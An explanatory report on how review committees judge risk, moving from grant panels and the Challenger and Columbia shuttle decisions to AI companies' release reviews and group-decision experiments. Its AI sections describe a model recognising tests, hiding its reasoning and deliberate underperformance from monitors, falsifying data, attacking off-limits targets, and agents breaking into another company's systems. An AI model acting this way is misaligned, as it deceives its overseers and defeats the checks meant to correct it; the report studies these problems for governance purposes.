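Most committees decide each case once, so nobody learns whether an equally qualified committee would have agreed. Elizabeth Pier and co-authors tested this in a 2017 study of how the US National Institutes of Health awards research grants. They formed four panels of experienced reviewers and gave them the same pool of real applications. Reviewers scored applications from 1 (best) to 9 before and after discussing them.

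Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. In a hypothetical example, two three-member panels review the same grant application, and each starts with scores of 2, 4 and 6, an average of 4. After discussion, everyone on the first panel gives it a 3 and everyone on the second gives it a 5. Each chair sees complete agreement, but the application's chance of funding now depends on which panel's score is used.

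Pier and her co-authors traced part of this to conversations about what the scores meant. A reviewer might tell a colleague that the colleague's written criticisms were harsher than the score, and the colleague would then change the score. Each panel developed its own standards this way. Safety review committees could do the same with terms such as "meaningful help" or "sufficient safeguards", so two committees could agree about everything a model can do but disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

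In a larger test in 2014, the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. Neither experiment shows which group was right, because nobody knows the true quality of a grant application or a paper. But if a question has a right answer, at least one of two committees that reach opposite decisions on it must be wrong.

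### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and the morning was far colder than at any earlier launch. The night before, engineers had warned that cold could keep the O-rings from sealing, in a telephone conference between the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and NASA, the US space agency. A presidential commission under William Rogers later questioned the participants and reconstructed the call.

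Thiokol's engineers in Utah knew the most about the seals. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had inspected the boosters from a January 1985 launch, when the seals were at about 53°F (12°C), and found soot where hot gas had blown past a seal. In laboratory tests, a compressed seal lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, knew that problems with the seals had led to a formal restriction on launches in 1985, which they had waived for six flights in a row. The senior officials who would approve the launch were not on the call and did not know about the waivers.

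Thiokol first recommended that NASA delay Challenger's launch until the seals were at least 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight. Its evidence seemed inconsistent because gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's charts did not compare damaged and undamaged flights across the full temperature range. The commission that investigated the accident later made that comparison, counting a flight as damaged if it had heat damage or leaking gas.

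| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

With only the seven damaged flights, four cold and three warm, temperature seems to make little difference. The 17 undamaged flights reveal the pattern, because all of them were warm. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

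$$\frac{7}{24}\times\frac{6}{23}\times\frac{5}{22}\times\frac{4}{21}\approx 0.0033$$

or about one in 300. This would have been strong evidence that cold damages the seals, although not that it would destroy a shuttle, since all four cold flights had landed safely. It also couldn't show exactly what would happen at around 30°F, far below the range of the data. Boisjoly and the philosopher Wade Robison, with other co-authors, later defended the engineers against critics of the charts, arguing that the critics had misunderstood both the engineers' argument and the data available to them.

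NASA's managers criticized the recommendation. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, called the data inconclusive and asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly told the commission that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified similarly.

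The rule from the start of the report shows why that reversal matters. If a disaster were a hundred times as bad as a delay, NASA should have launched only if the probability of disaster was below 1/101, or about 1%. Inconclusive evidence of danger could easily justify a higher probability than that. Demanding proof of danger before delaying means using a cut-off close to 100%.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch and did not poll the engineers. When Thiokol announced the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call had comments, and nobody objected. Allan McDonald,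 Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the launch after the call, but the officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The case only partly resembles a hidden profile, because the engineers did share their most important worry and the others on the call heard it. But no one drew the comparison that would have made the worry convincing, and it did not reach the people in charge. Thiokol also had something close to a veto, since Hardy would not overrule it, but this only made the company the target of the pressure.

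Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and again seven people died. A piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch, and the wing failed when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003. The accident board found that engineers had asked three times for photographs of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, and that managers did not obtain them. Engineers estimated the damage with a model designed for much smaller debris. As with Challenger, they had to show that the situation was unsafe. Columbia's managers also passed up a chance to get new evidence, whereas the failure at Challenger's launch was in not using the evidence people already had.

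### Groupthink and gradual acceptance

A popular explanation for such failures is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972 to explain American foreign-policy disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. The danger is greatest when the group is isolated, under stress and led by someone who makes their preference clear. The signs include members keeping doubts to themselves, pressure on those who disagree and a false impression that everyone agrees.

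The Challenger conference had several of these signs. Mason pressed Lund to change sides, and the engineers' silence at the end could be mistaken for consent. In 1989 James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the commission's report and found more that supported the groupthink account than contradicted it. But the commission wrote its report to explain a disaster, so it paid more attention to what went wrong.

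The theory has held up less well as a general account. Philip Tetlock and co-authors had readers rate historical accounts of how governments made ten decisions. Isolation and poor procedures were associated with signs of groupthink, but close relationships and stress were not. In a laboratory test by Matie Flowers, groups produced fewer solutions and used fewer facts when their leaders pushed a preferred answer. It made no difference how close-knit the groups were. The warning about leaders therefore has better support than the claim that close-knit groups reason badly.

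In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a rival explanation for Challenger, that the fatal mistake had developed over years through what she called the normalization of deviance. Since early in the programme, the joint had not behaved as its designers intended. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and came to expect that level of damage. The next, slightly worse result seemed like a small step from normal. People mostly followed the rules, which required numerical evidence, so the engineers' unease about the cold counted for little on the night before the launch.

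Safe flights are evidence that damage is tolerable, but weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that damaged seals are harmless or that they cause a disaster on one flight in ten. After seven flights with damaged seals land safely, the likelihood ratio for danger is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the probability that the seals are dangerous falls only from 50% to 32%. If the next flight will be much colder, the earlier flights are even weaker evidence that it will be safe.

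The two explanations can both be partly true, but they suggest different remedies. If groupthink was the problem, a better meeting on 27 January might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, NASA needed to check much earlier whether its idea of acceptable damage had drifted. The same drift could happen in an AI company if reviewers accepted safeguards that miss 1% of harmful requests, then 2% for the next model because nothing bad had happened, and then 4%. Each committee could reason carefully about the latest change while nobody compared the current standard with the original one. The Columbia board found a similar history with the foam, which had come off on so many earlier flights that managers came to see it as a maintenance problem.

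### Missing comparisons

None of these records includes an individual who decided the same case alone, with the same evidence and responsibility. Boisjoly might have decided better than the group that approved the Challenger launch, but a company choosing one person to decide might well have chosen Mason or Mulloy. Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months before the launch that the seals could lead to deaths. To know how much weight such a memo deserves, however, NASA would also have needed to count the equally serious warnings that came before safe flights.

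Like Thiokol's charts, books about famous disasters leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong. If managers pressed reluctant engineers before 90% of disastrous launches and 80% of safe ones, an investigator who studied only the disasters would find pressure in most of them. But the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so knowing about the pressure would hardly help predict the next disaster. The FDA and Federal Reserve studies avoid this problem by including ordinary meetings. An AI company could avoid it by keeping the same records for releases that went well as for those that went badly.

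## Rules and recorded decisions of AI companies' review bodies

AI companies publish detailed rules about who reviews a model but very little about what happens in any one review. The rules at least show how many people judge the evidence, what they read and whether anyone has to follow their advice.

### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's review committee is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members for renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or delegate, who decides on the release and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The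 board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The theorems about majorities and vetoes apply only loosely here, because the chair sums up the group's views and the chief executive decides, and neither has to count votes. The group can still do better than its chair if the chair draws out what each reviewer knows. If members hear the chair's view first, they may mostly repeat it, as people did in the online networks where opinions drifted towards that of the person at the centre. Members also need leadership to reappoint them, which gives them some reason not to object too often. The framework also asks them to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

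Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, two people decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Before they decide, Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The two receive the report and the comments. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

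| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and commenters |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| The board's usual part | Can review and reverse | Learns of the decision afterwards |
| When the board must approve | No standing requirement | When the case leans heavily on marginal risk |

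Marginal risk is the extra danger that one company's model adds to the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10% without the new model and 11% with it, and that a catastrophe would do 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe model, which does harm D. If the company counts the full 11%, the expected harm is 2.2 D from releasing the model and only 0.89 D from holding it back, so the company should wait. But waiting would remove only one percentage point of the risk. If the company counts only that point, the expected harm from release is 0.2 D, and it should go ahead. If ten companies reason this way, each may be right about its own contribution while the total risk keeps growing.

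Anthropic requires explicit approval from both the board and the Trust when marginal risk plays a "major role" in the case. The policy gives judgment calls about its own interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would presumably also decide whether a case meets that threshold. The officer is one of the two people who can otherwise decide without the board. OpenAI's framework sets conditions instead of requiring an extra vote. The company may relax its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

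Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving releases, so a model may reach the public before the full round of internal comment on its risks.

Three other large developers described broadly similar arrangements in frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind assigned internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, to review its response plans. Microsoft sent test results and a recommendation to the executives responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates, for a final decision. At Meta, reviewers from several disciplines assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the model, demand more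 safeguards or ask for more testing. In all of these companies, the people who decide also work for the company, so they may share its blind spots.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use those assessments in release decisions, and govern the process internally. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers.

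The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing those risks. They also agree to let staff challenge decisions about risk and not to punish staff who raise concerns. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

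OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the older framework's, covering any risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary are responsible for oversight for European purposes, so two boards now have some responsibility for the same model. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable developments would undermine that judgment, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

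That last duty could help a committee avoid the gradual acceptance of damage that Vaughan described at NASA, because later reviewers could compare their standard with the one on file. But neither California nor the EU tells companies how their reviewers should reach a verdict, so a company can comply without holding a vote or recording any reviewer's individual estimate.

### Who sees the evidence, and when

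OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works mainly from the Capabilities Report, so the staff who compile it decide which odd observations count as noteworthy. The group can correct for this by asking for deeper research or an independent expert's opinion, but only if it suspects something is missing. Other employees can request a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

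Anthropic shares more, giving at least 200 employees the complete report and everyone with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. Having more readers can help a great deal even if each is unlikely to notice a mistake. If each of 200 readers has an independent 1% chance of spotting some flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If each reader who spots it has only a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that the company hears about it falls to 63%. Real readers would do worse because people who work on the same models tend to miss the same things.

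But the promise to those 200 employees covers the final report. By the time they read it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so anyone who finds a flaw has to ask them to reopen their decision. Comments on the draft come before approval and go to the decision-makers with the report. This is an advantage over the Challenger launch, where the officials who gave final approval never heard that engineers had objected. The policy does not specify whether the decision-makers receive the comments in full or in summary, and a summary could easily leave out the most important comment.

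Anthropic must arrange an external review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and omits from its public version information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. It gained that power, and the right to approve the reviewers, in April 2026, according to the version history on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation should not depend on companies like Anthropic for its survival.

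Anthropic sends the report to these reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Ordinarily, the board receives the report only after the two executives have decided. The comments may therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board first sees the report, when the model could already be in use, so for now they are more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and says it will try to have the external review finished before the board's.

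The reviewers see nearly everything, including material the public version omits, and publish their view of whether the omissions are reasonable. That gives outsiders a way to judge redactions they can't read. But the review covers the report and does not require new tests, so the reviewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a misleading score.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

The best-documented decision of 2026 is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. The release followed an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to secure its research systems.

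| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | Body it named |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and paused work that fell short of new security rules | None |
| 18 August | Its largest planned training run was on hold | None |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, its safeguards were sufficient, and the large run had restarted on 28 August | None |
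| 3 September | It released Astra | Safety Advisory Group and leadership |

Most of these announcements use "we" throughout, without identifying who made each decision. The clearest account of who did what is one sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release. According to that sentence, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card attributes the earlier conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level only to "we". The four announcements in August and September do not mention the board or its safety committee, so they don't show whether the board reviewed the release, approved it or simply learned about it.

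The August decision placed the burden of proof on showing safety, as NASA's rules originally had. OpenAI tightened its security because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it was above. The company applies the same principle when monitoring its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm that calls in the safety, security and research teams when an AI agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default makes it much harder for a confident manager to avoid precautions by calling the evidence inconclusive.

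The evidence about Astra's hacking ability was strong but not entirely consistent. The outside firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see such an attack. They let Astra work on a widely used browser without giving it any ideas, and it produced a working attack after 29 hours. They then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

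A committee would have been wrong to average these findings, because one working attack proves that the ability exists, while a failed attempt shows only that it did not appear under those conditions. The group therefore faced something close to an intellective task. The case also shows the value of colleagues checking each other's results, since the browser was missing protections and the first success alone would have made Astra seem more capable than it was.

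Whether the safeguards were good enough was much more a matter of judgment. In their favour, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in tests that used tricks to get round its safety training, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A limited release like this is a useful third option for a divided committee, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days.

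There were also reasons to wait. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, it was still carrying out a new round of attacks on them. By the time the system card appeared two days later, OpenAI had found additional tricks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and had put countermeasures in place. The public record gives no date for the Safety Advisory Group's meeting, so it is unclear whether the group waited for those results before making its recommendation.

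For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also says that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI was still describing the revision as future work. It had by then written stricter security requirements, which may be the safeguards the framework calls for. But reviewers had to judge Astra against a standard that the company was still developing, which makes it harder to notice if the standard slips.

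Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, although its rules required one only for models above the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle doubt, since publishing an unnecessary report does far less harm than failing to publish a needed one.

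### One flaw in many tests

Passing 20 tests should reassure reviewers more than passing one only if the tests can fail separately, although reviewers naturally feel safer with more passes. When tests tend to make the same errors, each extra test adds less information, just as each extra committee member does when members tend to make the same errors.

OpenAI found and corrected a simple error that affected several of its biology tests. Astra refuses many questions that could help someone make a weapon, and the tests counted those refusals as wrong answers. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that signals concern under OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%. Refusals also lowered Astra's scores on the company's other tests for this threshold, so a committee that saw only the raw scores would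 have seen several tests that all understated the model's ability.

A model that suspects it is in a test is harder to correct for. Suppose that reviewers put the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%, and that a dangerous model would misbehave in any one test 30% of the time if it noticed nothing unusual. Safe models never misbehave. Now let a be the share of dangerous models that recognise tests and behave perfectly in all of them. The likelihood ratio of n clean tests is

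$$a+(1-a)\times 0.7^{\,n}$$

| Clean tests | Danger if no model recognises tests | Danger if half the dangerous models do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 4% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 11% |

With a = 0.5, no number of clean tests can bring the probability below 11%, because every test wrongly passes the same models. Dietrich and List found the same kind of limit for jurors who share their evidence. To get the probability below 11%, reviewers need a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does in real use.

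This problem has already arisen with Astra. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort and in 51% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. Yet Apollo concluded that, because Astra suspected a test so often and the testing period was so short, the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Reviewers applying Bayes' rule would therefore give these results a likelihood ratio close to 1.

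OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, with the computer systems simulated. Astra did something seriously objectionable in 34 of them and its predecessor in 73. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. The replay is better evidence than a staged test, and its results make it less likely that suspicion explains the whole improvement.

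But the check works only if the model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's and that Astra is better at controlling what appears there. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for the earlier model. Several of OpenAI's other safeguards, including the monitors that look for misbehaviour, use the same written reasoning, so if it becomes less informative, they get worse along with the checks on the tests.

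Suspicion that a setting is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, the UK institute saw Astra attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly inferred that nobody could get hurt, the result is weaker evidence of danger. The institute had not settled whether this was the reason when Astra was released, and noted that other models had described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

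Still, this test added information that OpenAI's own tests had missed. In the company's tests with planted targets, Astra never tried to attack anything off limits, while its predecessor tried in 56% of runs. A committee that had seen only those results might have concluded that the problem was solved. The institute based its test on different incidents, so its errors were less likely to match those in OpenAI's tests. But both had the weakness of using simulations that a clever model might recognize as simulations.

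The risk extends to tests of ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, Astra's accuracy fell, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor caught nearly all of the previous model's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such cheating. Astra was following instructions, so the test shows that it can hide its abilities but doesn't show that it does so without being told to.

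This objection doesn't affect the Critical designation in cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. It matters much more for the findings that Astra was below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in automating AI research, because both rest on low scores. In biology, Astra fell short on all four current tests for the Critical level, some by wide margins. But OpenAI set the passing marks for three of those tests partly through surveys of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing the marks was difficult. If the same 14 people answered each survey and overestimated how much ability a weapon requires, all three marks would be too high.

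### The dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

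In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and argue that they stayed within the company's practice at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that was helping to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they say OpenAI was working out its rules for that investigation as it went along. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with other companies, and says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported it within minutes.

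These accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, employees can break it in good faith because it is unclear, and the punishment can frighten their colleagues whatever its motive. Outsiders can't tell whether the rule was clear or the penalty proportionate without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages in question.

The dismissals matter to a review committee mainly because they may change whether other employees report worrying observations. Korbak et al. fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They offer no survey or count to support this, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute, but they know the staff well. Even a modest drop in reporting would make an absence of reports less reassuring. Suppose that 30% of models have a serious problem that exactly one employee has noticed, and that this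 employee tells the reviewers 80% of the time. If the reviewers hear nothing, the odds of a problem are 3/7 × 0.2, which is a probability of about 8%. If fear reduces the reporting rate to 50%, that probability rises to about 18%.

Reviewers who don't know that people have become more cautious will still infer 8% from silence. They won't discover the error from the reports they receive, because employees have decided not to send the evidence that would reveal it. The chair of a review group could ask people directly instead of waiting for them to come forward, though a frightened employee may not answer honestly.

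The case also affects how evidence passes between OpenAI and independent evaluators. All three researchers worked on problems that outside groups were also studying, and Korbak had helped to look for the cause of the decline in Astra's monitorability. OpenAI listed that decline among the main points of its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, so the review did not keep at least this piece of bad news from the public. The letter urges OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In November, the company named the four organisations that now examine its models from within, which suggests that it did not use the dismissals as a reason to end such work. The letter's request for clear rules on what staff may tell outsiders is just as important, because staff who are unsure of the rules will usually share much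 less than they are allowed to.

Both companies have formal channels for dissent. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations and commits the company to investigating them. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, has more than one person who can receive them, protects those who make them from retaliation, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. But these channels mainly handle broken rules. An engineer who thinks a test underestimated a model has an opinion about evidence rather than a violation to report, and needs a way to get that opinion into the file the reviewers read.

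### What outsiders cannot check

The published record shows that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation about Astra and that leadership found the safeguards sufficient, but not how close the decision was. Five reviewers could have recommended release if each put the probability of severe harm at 2%, or if three put it at 1% and two at 40%. The mean in the second case is about 17%, and a good chair would also want to know what the two worried members had seen.

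Outsiders would need members' estimates from before the meeting to tell whether discussion made the group more accurate than its average member, or even whether it changed anyone's mind. They would also need a record of votes and dissents to tell whether leadership usually follows the group, as the FDA usually followed its panels, or whether the group has learned to recommend what leadership wants. In either case, outsiders without that record would see only a series of recommendations that leadership accepted.

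Some of the underlying claims can be checked. OpenAI is reporting the flaws that Astra found to the organisations that maintain the software, and they can confirm that the flaws are real. The judgment that safeguards reduce a risk enough is much harder to test, because a year without a major attack would prove little and a successful attack would show only that the risk was not zero.

Companies also control which of their past judgments they review. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will discuss whether earlier decisions to use certain models internally still seem reasonable given new information. That is more than most committees do, but the company is assessing its own decisions. About once a year, it also hires an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but this review doesn't assess whether its decisions turned out well.

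## Tested procedures and how a review committee could use them

AI companies publish little about how their reviewers run meetings. Psychologists, however, have tested many ways to run them, and several obvious methods failed. Most of these tests use hidden profiles, so they measure how well a group brings out information that only some members have.

### Warnings, expert roles and structure

*Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) lists early interventions that had disappointing results. Groups still favoured shared facts when experimenters warned them that members had different information, and when experimenters held members accountable for the decision. Moving the discussion to computers mostly failed to help as well.

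Telling groups to collect all the information before stating preferences did not reduce the imbalance either. Starting with the facts can still improve decisions, as it did in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, because a group may mention enough private facts even if it spends most of its time on shared ones.

Telling reviewers who is expert in what helps more than a general warning that somebody has something to add, because they then know whom to ask. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser et al., 1995) studied groups whose members had assigned expert roles. Nicholson and colleagues count assigning these roles among the few methods that improved both the exchange of information and the decision. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) also reports that groups weigh information better when all members know who is expert in what.

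In their meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups also shared more information when their discussion was structured and when members cooperated. Talking more is no substitute, since groups that talked more tended to share less unique information, as Jarrett (2009) notes in *How to improve group decision making*.

The stepladder is a structured method in which members join a discussion one at a time. In an experiment described in *Extending the stepladder technique* (Rogelberg and O'Connor, 1998), two people discussed a wilderness survival problem for seven minutes before a third joined them for another seven, and then a fourth. These groups found better solutions than groups whose members all started together, and could even do better than their most expert member.

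Donovan tested several techniques together in *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, which had 44 groups of four students run a fictional film studio. Groups that received the combined intervention shared more private information and made better decisions than the other groups. They also outperformed individuals. The result suggests that combining techniques can work, but it doesn't show which of them a company could drop.

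### Real and staged disagreement

Disagreement can make a group examine its evidence more thoroughly. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each rival had four good and six bad. But each student read only some of these facts, selected to make the best candidate look worst. The psychologists then formed groups of three whose members had either agreed or disagreed in their first choices.

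| Members before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

A majority vote without discussion could not have found the best candidate in the second or third row, so discussion helped these groups. Still, 26% is about what they would have achieved by picking among the four candidates at random. Disagreement alone helped groups escape a wrong consensus but did not reliably lead them to the right answer.

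Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the information instead of 54%. Groups with one dissenter succeeded as often as groups in which all three members wanted different candidates. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from disagreement, but they tried to create it by handing out conflicting information, while Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors formed groups based on people's actual preferences.

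A company that can't find someone who sincerely disagrees could assign committee members to argue for different options. Greitemeyer and colleagues tested this with 28 three-person groups. In half of the groups, each member argued for each of three options for three minutes. These groups mentioned 44% of the private information, compared with 38% in the other groups, and the gap grew with practice. But their decisions were not clearly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of decisions on hidden profiles were right, and no group found the right option unless at least one member had preferred it from the start.

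The experiment was small, with only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. Even so, it shows that new facts can have little effect on a group's decision. In 74 of the 81 cases where a majority or all of the members had agreed beforehand, the group chose what those members had originally wanted. Klocke (2007), in *Decision Making in Small Groups*, points out that members must notice and understand a fact before it can affect their decision. A review committee therefore needs a step after each finding in which members either change their estimates or explain why they haven't.

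Devil's advocates, who argue against a view because someone asked them to, also seem less effective than sincere dissenters. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocacy, which differed in whether people knew the advocate's real opinion and what it was. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than all three. In one of Charlan Nemeth's comparisons, both sides used identical arguments that the researchers had written in advance, so the words can't explain the difference (*How to Make the Best Decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018). Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist).

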